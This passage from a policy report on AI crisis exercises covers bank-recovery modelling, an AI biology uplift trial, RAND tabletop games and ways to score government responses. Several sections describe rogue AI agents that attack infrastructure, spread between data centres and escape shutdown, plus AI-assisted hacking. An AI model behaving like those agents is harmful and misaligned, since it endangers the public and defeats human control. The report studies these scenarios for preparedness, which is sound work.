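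Defenders may lose access to AI when they need it. The ESRB reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from EU institutions, citing US export controls. An organiser could give banks a good AI tool at the start of the exercise and take it away on the second day.

The quality of the defences is another assumption to check. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. A deficiency doesn't necessarily let attackers in, but it would be unrealistic for a scenario to assume that every bank has installed every fix.

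### An attacker who adapts

The designer should write down what the attackers would do after each likely response. Suppose criminals lock the records of six hospitals and demand payment within 48 hours. If the hospitals restore the records from backups, the criminals threaten to publish them. If the police seize the criminals' servers, the criminals go quiet for a day and return on others. If the hospitals pay, the criminals unlock four hospitals' records and demand more money for the other two.

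The attackers need limits too, or whoever plays them can always win. The designer should decide beforehand what money, staff and tools they have, and what would make them stop. An attacker who uses up a stolen password in the first hour should not get another just to keep the story moving.

Successful defence can also bring the crisis forward. In the ESRB's disruption scenario, the attackers can no longer hide their use of the model and fear that it will leak, so they start early with whatever access they already have. Participants who detect an intruder might therefore have to decide whether to remove him immediately or watch him covertly to learn how far he has got. This decision would be meaningless if the exercise started the attack at a fixed time regardless of what participants did.

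Attackers adapt between attacks as well. In the earlier example, attacking the small bank was worth £100,000 to the gang. If better security halves the chance of success, the attack is worth only £50,000, which is no more than it costs, and the gang may try the bank next door. In an exercise with one bank, this would look like a success, even though an exercise with the whole sector might show just as many victims as before.

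### Setting severity from recent attacks

Evidence from autumn 2026 supports scenarios with many simultaneous victims. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes by 2027.

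Japan has more precise figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The October rate was about 52 reports a day, roughly five times the September rate. Between April and mid-October, the incidents exposed the data of a cumulative 260 million people. That total is about twice Japan's population because many people were victims more than once.

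These figures leave out financial and telecoms firms, so they don't show how often attackers got into banks. They also count reports, and a company may discover a breach long after it happened. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of the Japanese news site Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's totals don't separate those attacks from the rest, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of the fivefold rise AI caused.

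The ECB's attack data comes from a repository of publicly reported attacks that involve politics or critical infrastructure, so it misses many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand money. The repository also widened its criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase, as EconoTimes notes.

A designer can use this evidence to estimate the number of victims, but not how long they are out of action. Most of the Japanese reports concern exposed data, and a bank can have a million customer records exposed and still process payments. Engineers are a better source for the duration. The NCSC's finding also suggests that a severe attack could begin with 20 firms that have all failed to install the same security fix.

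### Twenty banks and five recovery teams

The number of victims matters most when they all need the same help. Suppose an attack disables 20 banks, and the country has five specialist teams that can rebuild a bank's systems. Each team handles one bank at a time and takes three days, so five banks return every three days and the last five return on day 12.

The day on which the last bank returns is:

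last day = 3 × (banks hit ÷ teams, rounded up)

| Banks hit | 5 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| 10 | Day 6 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| 20 | Day 12 | Day 6 | Day 3 |
| 40 | Day 24 | Day 12 | Day 6 |

A bank tested alone would conclude that it can recover in three days, and it would pass if its impact tolerance were five days. In the 20-bank attack with five teams, 15 of the banks would exceed that limit, even though each bank's plan was accurate when written.

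The total harm grows faster than the number of victims. With five teams, 20 banks are out of action for a combined 150 days, or 7.5 days each on average. With 40 banks, the total is 540 days, or 13.5 days each. Doubling the number of victims causes 3.6 times as much disruption because banks wait longer, on average, for a team.

The order in which the teams restore the banks also affects how long customers wait. Suppose the five largest banks have 60% of the customers and the other 15 share the rest equally. The average customer waits 5.4 days if the teams restore the largest banks first, and 9.6 days if they restore them last. But the teams work for private companies, which may serve whoever signed a contract first. Participants would have to find out whether anyone has the authority to change the order, and decide what to tell the customers of a small bank at the end of the queue.

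Adaptive attackers can make the queue longer. If they get back into one restored bank after each of the first four rounds, four banks are still down on day 12, and the last ones return on day 15. The teams might prevent this by spending an extra day on each bank to make sure the attackers are gone. With four rounds of four days, the last banks would return on day 16, one day later than with the faster method. The slower method could still be better, since the attackers might not stop after four rounds.

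AI could help both the attackers and the defenders. If it cuts the repair time from three days to two, all 20 banks are back by day 8. But if it also lets the attackers hit 40 banks, the last ones return on day 16, and the country is worse off than if neither side had used AI.

All these numbers are invented, but an organiser could replace the most important ones by asking the recovery companies how many clients they could help in the same week.

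### Biological misuse

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift relevant to biological weapons directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The others had the internet without AI. All participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five laboratory tasks that together represent the skills for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests.

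AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check.

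There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI slightly reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

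The trial was also less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, though better evidence against a very large effect from those models on those tasks.

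Some of the trial's limits mean it could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. But the participants were novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer from an AI model, and someone with training might get much more out of the model. The models are also several generations old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

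AI developers now treat some of their models as more dangerous than this. Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

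Developers use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, not to estimate how many people could carry out an attack. For an exercise, the most defensible choice of attacker is probably a small group with some scientific training that uses AI to fill gaps in its knowledge of an existing type of weapon. A scenario in which a complete beginner succeeds because of a chatbot would contradict the results of the best available trial. A novel weapon would need to be clearly labeled as an assumption.

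Many biological exercises can avoid the question by starting with the outbreak. In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference held a tabletop exercise in which senior officials and experts faced a fictional pandemic of mpox, then called monkeypox. They learned only partway through that terrorists had released an engineered strain. By the end of the exercise, the fictional pandemic had killed about 270 million people. The organisers concluded that governments need plans with triggers agreed in advance, so that they act on early warnings instead of waiting for certainty.

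That exercise did not involve AI, but a health ministry would face much the same problems if it had, because hospitals would need beds and masks whether or not an AI had advised the terrorists. AI matters more before the release and during the investigation. For example, an AI developer might notice a worrying series of questions weeks before the release. An exercise could test whether the developer's staff know whom to tell, whether the law allows them to hand over a user's conversations, and whether anybody at the health ministry would understand the warning.

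### What to publish

The Kotz retraction is a good argument for publishing scenarios in full, as the NGFS does, because outside researchers found the errors by examining the paper's data and methods. An error that large in a secret misuse scenario could distort budgets for years before anyone noticed. Smaller firms, which rarely get invited to exercises, can also run a published scenario themselves.

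But publishing a misuse scenario could help attackers, and participants may prepare for the published attack and neglect others.

Several organisations share scenarios without publishing them in full. The ESRB's scenarios describe the attackers' motives and the kinds of institution they attack, but don't explain how to break in. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, planned a series of scenarios, including cybercrime and a human pandemic, that give the economic losses for 107 countries at three levels of severity. ORX, an association of financial firms, keeps a library of more than 1,450 scenarios for subscribers only. Each of its 70 or so subscribers must contribute anonymised scenarios every year, so firms can learn from one another without making the scenarios public.

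For most AI exercises, the best compromise is to publish the consequences and withhold the methods. The public version might say that a criminal group with ten members and a downloadable AI model has stopped card payments at eight banks for three days, but not which flaw the group used or which supplier it went through. Outsiders could then check the three-day outage, but not whether such a group could cause it. The regulator should therefore show the full version to a few outside experts and publish their opinion of it.

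Information about consequences can be sensitive too. If a regulator announced that the country could restore only five banks at a time, attackers would know to hit more than five. The regulator could use an invented number in the public scenario and keep the real one secret until the country had more trained recovery teams.

Secrecy of this kind needs an end date, or it will start to protect firms from embarrassment. Software researchers customarily report a flaw privately and often give the supplier up to 90 days to fix it before they tell the public. A regulator could set a similar deadline for weaknesses that an exercise reveals, though some would need longer, since a bank can't replace its main cloud provider in 90 days.

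Biological scenarios should reveal less than cyber ones, because a weakness can't be patched in a population as it can in software. Hospitals need to know how many patients will arrive, how ill they will be and how the disease spreads, but they don't need to know how anyone made it. The disease can also be fictional. When a real mpox outbreak began in 2022, conspiracy theorists pointed to an mpox exercise from the previous year as proof that somebody had planned it. Using an invented disease would have made that claim harder to make, and would have avoided hinting at which real diseases worry experts most.

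## Playing the scenario with decision-makers

Analysts do most of the work in a climate exercise, which can take many months. A tabletop exercise instead puts the people who would have to make the decisions in one room for a few hours and records what they decide and what gets in their way. Governments, companies and research groups have already played many AI scenarios in this way.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

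In the example of the invented cloud provider whose four data centres serve 40 hospitals, the organisers start by handing out roles, such as the health minister, the governor of the central bank and the provider's head of security. Ideally, people play their own jobs, because a real minister's lawyer knows what the minister can order. Stand-ins are easier to book, but they may have to guess what their characters can order.

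The facilitator briefs the players on the situation and on what they may assume, for example that today's laws still apply. Players can receive different information. If only the provider's engineer learns that copies of the AI agents are still running, the organisers can see how long the news takes to reach the minister and whether it is still accurate when it does.

During play, the facilitator hands out injects, pieces of new information that force a decision. For example, the facilitator might announce that agents have appeared in a second data centre and that the provider needs an answer within 15 minutes. If the organisers fit 72 hours of a crisis into a three-hour session, each minute of play represents 24 minutes of the crisis, and a five-minute discussion uses up two hours of it. They can avoid this by stopping the clock and jumping from one decision to the next, but that removes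 much of the time pressure.

Players have to make specific decisions. If one says "We would work with the provider," a good facilitator asks who would give the order, under which law, and how it would reach the provider if email were down.

The facilitator also has to rule on what happens next, such as whether a shutdown ordered by the minister stops the agents. The organisers can fix the answer beforehand, ask an expert in the room, or choose a probability and roll dice. Three rulings that could each go either way produce eight possible games, and the players see only one.

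In the debrief, players compare what they thought was happening with what really was, and list what they lacked. The minister may find out only then that the engineer had known about the copies for an hour. Some organisers also ask players what somebody could have done a year earlier.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND has run hundreds of these games about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In autumn 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. Researchers had used the same method to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems in the 1990s, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

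An AI game has two turns and 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They often play the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis and recommend a response, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

The "Robot Insurgency" game deals with loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories and do not communicate.

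In all four runs, the players' decisions depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because a government can hardly do both at once, the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

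Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but the players doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how much harm a shutdown would cause. They fell back on the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors to decide what to protect, but that list is far too broad for an engineer to use in deciding which machines to disconnect. In the second turn, all the groups wanted to strike back at the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted to encourage people to destroy suspect machines themselves, while others feared that the public would wreck equipment the country needed.

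In another RAND game, "Two Moonshots", which involves no attack, China starts a $200 billion, 12-month programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A US company then says it has already developed AGI and asks for the government's support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players had to judge whether such technical claims were true and wanted the government to get better at judging them. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China advised speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

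RAND has played a biological scenario too, "Viral Uplift", which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten times with 119 participants.

### Games about the race to build AI

RAND's games usually start with a crisis, while Intelligence Rising covers the years leading up to one. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the game, in which typically four teams play AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. A session takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, who co-created the game and also proposed the severity classes for loss-of-control incidents, told Axios that the creators had tried hard to make it shorter, but "it just doesn't work".

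Three lead facilitators looked back on the 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that races between the teams were destabilising, that teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal one another's technology. An independent interviewer used structured questions to draw out these lessons, but they rest largely on the facilitators' impressions, and a facilitator who expects races to end badly may best remember the games in which they did.

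The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote its "AI 2027" scenario, and other groups have since adapted its game. Sentient Futures, which works on AI and animal welfare, played the original game once to learn how it worked, then rewrote it. In one version, players represented governments, AI developers, farming companies, campaigners, funders and the media, and negotiated over four rounds in three hours. The format is useful because others can rewrite it so easily, but each new version depends on its organisers' starting forecast, and Sentient Futures calls its own forecast amateur.

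### Government exercises

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. Participants said that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco that September, on an incident in the financial sector.

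Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, took a broader approach in March 2025, closer to scenario planning than to rehearsing a crisis. It and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, spent a day on possible AI futures with about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging of these futures.

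In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries played cabinet members and rehearsed their response to criminals using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and pressure on the developer was no longer enough.

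The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also couldn't check the developer's account of its own model. National agencies had no overview of which vital systems were most exposed, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. The officials found that specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence.

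The US Army used a looser format in April 2026. Its article *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon with 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, aimed at speeding up the use of AI agents in cyber defence. According to Breaking Defense, each executive suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict and then took questions from officers and officials. This format is good for collecting ideas, but it can't show whether one executive's plan would interfere with another's, because the suggestions have no consequences later in the game.

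### Planning for the day after

AI companies and banks also privately prepare for different parts of an AI catastrophe. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are working through how the public and politicians might turn on them. The executives expect the trigger to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

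The companies examine worst-case scenarios, but Curi found their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of new regulation passing now, and want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a first disaster. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Large US banks have worked on how to protect accounts, reassure customers and continue operating during a large attack, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026). The government requires critical industries, including banks, to plan for disasters. Banks also worry about customers who give AI agents their passwords, since an agent might then do something its owner never approved.

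At least some AI companies prepare for more than the politics described in Curi's report. OpenAI, for example, has written rules for pausing its agents after a serious alert. But a bank trying to restore its payments may need a developer to say within an hour which agents are involved and how to stop them. If the developer has planned mainly for hearings in Congress, the bank's question may go to a lawyer who is reluctant to put anything in writing. A joint exercise could cheaply reveal whether this would happen. Mills reports that it is unclear how far the federal government has planned for a crisis that spans both industries.

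### What a game can show

A game is good at revealing that something is missing. If two ministers each believe that the other has the power to close a data centre, one session is enough to expose the confusion. One session is also enough to reveal that nobody has a certain phone number, or that two agencies plan to use the same backup site.

Even these findings need checking afterwards. The players in Smith and colleagues' game, many of whom had worked in government, thought the US government was poorly placed to shut down infected machines, but this was an impression from a two-hour game. To check it, a lawyer would have to read the relevant laws and an engineer would have to try shutting down a machine.

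We learn much less when a group raises no problem. In "Robot Insurgency", players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks everyone planned to coordinate over. If a quarter of all groups would notice this, a single group has a 75% chance of missing it, and there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that four groups all miss it.

Agreement between groups is also easy to overrate. If 47% of similar groups would make a particular choice, four groups would all make it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). So even if all four groups make the same choice, we can't tell whether nearly all similar groups would make it or only about half. Even this calculation assumes that the organisers picked the groups at random, whereas RAND invited people partly on the recommendation of experts and other invitees.

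The American and European games led to the same conclusion, that officials need a better way to judge an AI system without relying on its developer. This is probably right, but the two sets of games are not independent, because RAND helped design both and used the same method.

Repeating the exercise can't show how likely an attack by rogue agents is, because RAND's researchers wrote the attack into the script. RAND doesn't claim it can, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

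The facilitators' choices also affect what players do. In the second turn of "Robot Insurgency", players received confirmation that AI agents were responsible, and all four groups then wanted to cooperate with China. If the facilitators had left the culprit uncertain for nine days, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in, some groups might have spent the whole game preparing for conflict with China.

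So does the choice of players. The four "Robot Insurgency" groups were very different:

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Smith and colleagues pool the findings, so a reader can't tell whether the officials in the last run behaved differently from the junior analysts in the third run. Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience. This matters little for thinking up risks, which analysts may do better than officials, but more for learning how a real cabinet would behave.

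Games provide better evidence when researchers run many of them and change one thing at a time. An article in War on the Rocks uses data from a war game called Tantalus to compare cyber operations with conventional attacks. Threats of punishment were as likely to deter players from cyber operations as from conventional attacks, but players made such threats far less often when they faced a possible cyber operation. The comparison is informative because both kinds of attack were studied within the same game, but it doesn't show how often a real government would back down.

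An AI exercise could copy this design by putting a developer's engineer in the room for ten groups but not for another ten, then comparing how long the groups took to decide on a shutdown. If the groups with an engineer were much faster, a government would have a reason to keep one on call. RAND is considering a similar version of "Robot Insurgency" that would let players identify the attacker quickly, to see whether this helps.

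### AI systems as players

Twenty games with senior officials would be very hard to arrange, so researchers have tried using AI models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models simulating such teams in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were fairly similar overall, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the models also simulated the discussion, the imaginary players agreed far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

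Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but the result is still a reason to check whether simulated players disagree, misunderstand one another and defend their own departments as people do. A tabletop exercise is often worth running because of this behaviour, and a simulation in which everyone is reasonable would miss it.

An AI model can also play just the opponent. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries played an Arctic war game against an AI model acting as Russia. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible (NSI, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). CSIS's *Red Kraken*, on a 2026 cyber war game, concludes that a trained AI agent can mimic Beijing very effectively. It recommends further games that vary the amount of warning, the order of the attacks and how much companies cooperate.

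Plausibility is a limited standard, because specialists may share the same mistaken idea of how Russia would behave, but they at least have decades of Russian behaviour for comparison. A model playing an AI system that has escaped control would be harder to judge, since the closest thing to a record is the transcripts from incidents such as the one in July 2026. The model could still be useful, because it might do something the scriptwriter had not thought of. The facilitator should be able to overrule it, and it should have no access to real systems.

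### Who must take part, and who can make them

A shutdown exercise needs the people who can order one, the people who would carry it out, and somebody who can speak for those it would harm. Most of these people don't work for the government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to argue that governments are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time on their own. It assigns work to AI developers and cloud companies, as well as insurers, investors, unions and community groups. Not all of them need to take part, but a cabinet that plays alone will have to invent what the others would do.

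Bank supervisors can get institutions to take part relatively easily. The European Central Bank could require 110 banks to run a reverse stress test because it supervises them, although the Bank of England still relies on volunteers for its operational tests.

Governments have weaker powers over AI developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power and that developers don't tell its researchers how they train their models. In the United States, Mills reports that the federal government is relying on voluntary safety pledges. Curi mentions a proposal with bipartisan support that would require a kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

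The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Act provides these powers for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so the Commission can't use them to make a company's executives spend a day in a scenario exercise. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, with some exceptions, so the Commission might struggle to demand information about an internal model like the one that caused most of the damage in July. Still, a company that the Commission can fine has a good reason to accept its invitation.

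Developers have joined some exercises voluntarily. OpenAI took part in CISA's exercise of June 2024 and the Army's of April 2026. But those exercises dealt with an attack on an AI-enabled system and with AI's uses in defence. A company may be less keen to show officials how its own agents could escape, particularly if a regulator or someone suing it might later obtain the notes. Organisers could promise not to use what players say as evidence against them, as long as this doesn't protect a company that reveals a real breach. Governments could also make participation a condition of public contracts. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement this way to get more information from developers.

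An exercise needs less information than a full inspection. The players don't have to know how a developer trained its model, but they do need some facts about how it runs:

| Information from the developer | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|
| How many agents are running, and which outside systems they can reach | Which networks to isolate |
| Who can stop the agents at night, and how long it takes | Whether to wait for the developer or cut the power |
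| What records of the agents' actions exist, and who can read them | Whom to hold responsible, and when |
| Which other companies use the same model | Whether a replacement would have the same fault |
| What staff may legally tell a government in an emergency | Whom to call in the first hour |

The developer should supply most of this before the exercise. The organisers can then withhold some of the answers unless a player asks the right person.

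If a developer refuses to take part, a former employee could play its role. The officials would have to act on an account they couldn't check, as they did in the European exercises. That would test the government realistically, but it wouldn't show whether the developer's staff would answer the phone at night.

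## Scoring an exercise and acting on the findings

In an ordinary stress test, a bank that falls below its hurdle rate has to find more capital. An exercise in which a government decides whether to shut down a cloud provider has no equivalent threshold. Someone still has to judge how well the government did, assign the problems to people who can fix them, and check later that they did. Financial supervisors have several years of practice at this from climate stress tests, but Britain's pandemic exercises are a closer guide for AI because they tested governments instead of banks.

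### What to measure without a capital ratio

Time is the easiest thing to measure. An observer needs to note when the first sign of trouble appeared, when somebody raised the alarm, when the authorities decided what to do, and when their order took effect. The gaps add up to the total delay:

total delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out

Measuring detection time and decision time separately shows where the time went. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. With a delay that long, a government that had cut its decision time from four hours to two would have barely shortened the overall response.

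A minister who closes every data centre at the first alarm will score well for speed, but will also cut off 40 hospitals whenever a log file looks unusual. The organisers can guard against this by running a version in which the alarm is false and counting the needless shutdowns. They should also judge each decision by what the players knew when they made it, because a dice roll may have determined the outcome.

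Players often make good-faith mistakes about who has legal authority. A player who orders a provider to disconnect a system should have to name the law that permits the order, and a lawyer should check afterwards whether it does. The lawyer may find that a minister can give orders to the provider's British subsidiary but not to the parent company, whose engineers are the only people who can carry them out.

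The organisers compare how long each service was down with its impact tolerance. They need to set the tolerance before the exercise, because otherwise officials will be tempted to conclude that whatever happened was tolerable.

The organisers can find clashes over scarce resources by adding up what everybody's plans require:

strain = amount that all the plans need ÷ amount available

If the result is above 1, the players' plans can't all work at once. The organisers can calculate this for backup networks, specialist engineers, spare generators or anything else that several players mention.

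Finally, each result needs a note on how strong its evidence is. An observer can time a decision, but a provider's promise to shut down a building within an hour remains untested until its engineers try it.

### A score sheet for an invented shutdown

The invented cloud provider's data centres serve 40 hospitals. In this version of the exercise, AI agents will spread from one data centre to the others six hours after the first sign of trouble unless somebody shuts the first one down. The organisers therefore allow two hours to detect the problem, three to decide whether to shut down the data centre and one to do it.

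| Measure | Standard | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 2 hours | 4 hours | Observed in play |
| Time to decide | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | Observed in play |
| Time to carry out | 1 hour | 1 hour | Provider's claim |
| Legal authority | Minister can order a shutdown | Minister can only ask | Lawyer's check |
| Hospitals without patient records | At most 12 hours | 30 hours | Test at one hospital |
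| Technicians needed to restart hospital systems | No more than the 20 available | 80 | Hospitals' own plans |

The ministers beat their standard, but the total delay was 7.5 hours and the agents had already spread. To make up for the slow detection, the ministers would have had to decide within an hour. Improving the provider's alarms would probably be easier.

The last two rows need to be read together because the hospital that restored its records in 30 hours had both of the technicians it wanted. If all 40 hospitals need two technicians each for 30 hours, the strain on the 20 available technicians is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Only ten hospitals can restart at a time, so the last ten get their records back after 120 hours.

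Turning the sheet into a single mark would be a mistake. Suppose that a year later the government meets every standard except the one for legal authority. It would score five out of six, or 83%, which looks good. But if the provider refused to close the data centre, nobody would have the legal authority to force it, and the government's fast times in the other rows would help very little. An organiser who wants a headline result should report the failure most likely to stop the whole response.

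### From a climate stress test to fines

The European Central Bank eventually penalized two banks for failing to meet requirements that followed from its climate work, not for projecting large losses. The ECB had published a guide to managing climate and environmental risks in 2020 and ran its stress test in 2022. That November it sent banks feedback letters with timelines for managing these risks adequately, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*. It imposed binding requirements on banks that missed the deadlines, with penalties that built up for as long as a bank failed to comply.

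The Spanish lender ABANCA and the French bank Crédit Agricole were each late with a materiality assessment, an analysis of which climate and environmental risks could matter to the bank. Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules* describes ABANCA's fine as the first financial penalty of this kind. Crédit Agricole was fined three months later.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
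|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Penalty per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |
| Penalty announced | November 2025 | February 2026 |

The ABANCA figures come from the ECB (2025). The Crédit Agricole figures come from the law firm Peters & Peters' *Crédit Agricole fined by ECB for climate risk failings* and Disruption Banking's *ECB imposes periodic penalty payments on Crédit Agricole* (2026). Crédit Agricole paid about 35 times as much per day as ABANCA. The ECB considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the bank's daily turnover, which makes it harder for a large bank to dismiss the penalty as trivial.

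This method is useful for risks that nobody can measure. The ECB only had to check whether ABANCA had finished the assessment by the deadline, and did not need to know how much climate change would cost the bank. A government could do the same for AI by setting a date by which every large hospital must list the AI agents that have access to patient records.

However, a bank can comply without becoming any safer. ABANCA, quoted by CeFPro Connect, blamed its delay on the introduction of the new rules and said it was unrelated to the bank's commitment to sustainability. That may be true, but a finished assessment would not have proved the commitment either. The process also took three years from the feedback letters to the first penalty. After a similar delay, an AI exercise's findings might concern systems that are no longer in use.

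It is harder to show that supervisors changed what banks lend. Suppose lending to coal companies falls by 20% at banks that took part in a climate exercise and by 15% at similar banks that did not. The exercise can explain at most the five-percentage-point difference, because something else, such as cheaper renewable energy, was reducing lending everywhere. Even that difference is doubtful if the supervisor picked the banks with the most advanced climate plans, because those banks may have intended to lend less anyway.

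### The Bank of England's new expectations

On 3 December 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, replaced the expectations for climate risk that it had set in 2019. It thought firms' progress had been uneven. The PRA's *PS25/25* (2025) explains the changes and responds to the 59 replies to its proposals. The PRA's *SS5/25* (2025) sets out the new expectations.

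Firms had six months to compare their practices with the new expectations and write a plan for closing the gaps. Several had asked for a year, since many firms were unsure whether they had to close the gaps in that time too. The PRA clarified that they did not, but that supervisors could ask to see the review and the plan after the six months. This sequence is reasonable for AI findings too, because a firm can find out within months which suppliers it can't yet replace, even if replacing them takes years.

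The PRA now expects firms to show that they understand how climate scenario results affect their business decisions. This addresses a weakness in the Bank's 2021 exercise, where firms gave much the same answers whatever the scenario. A supervisor can ask a bank which loan it priced differently because of a scenario. If the bank can't name one, it probably did the analysis only to satisfy the supervisor.

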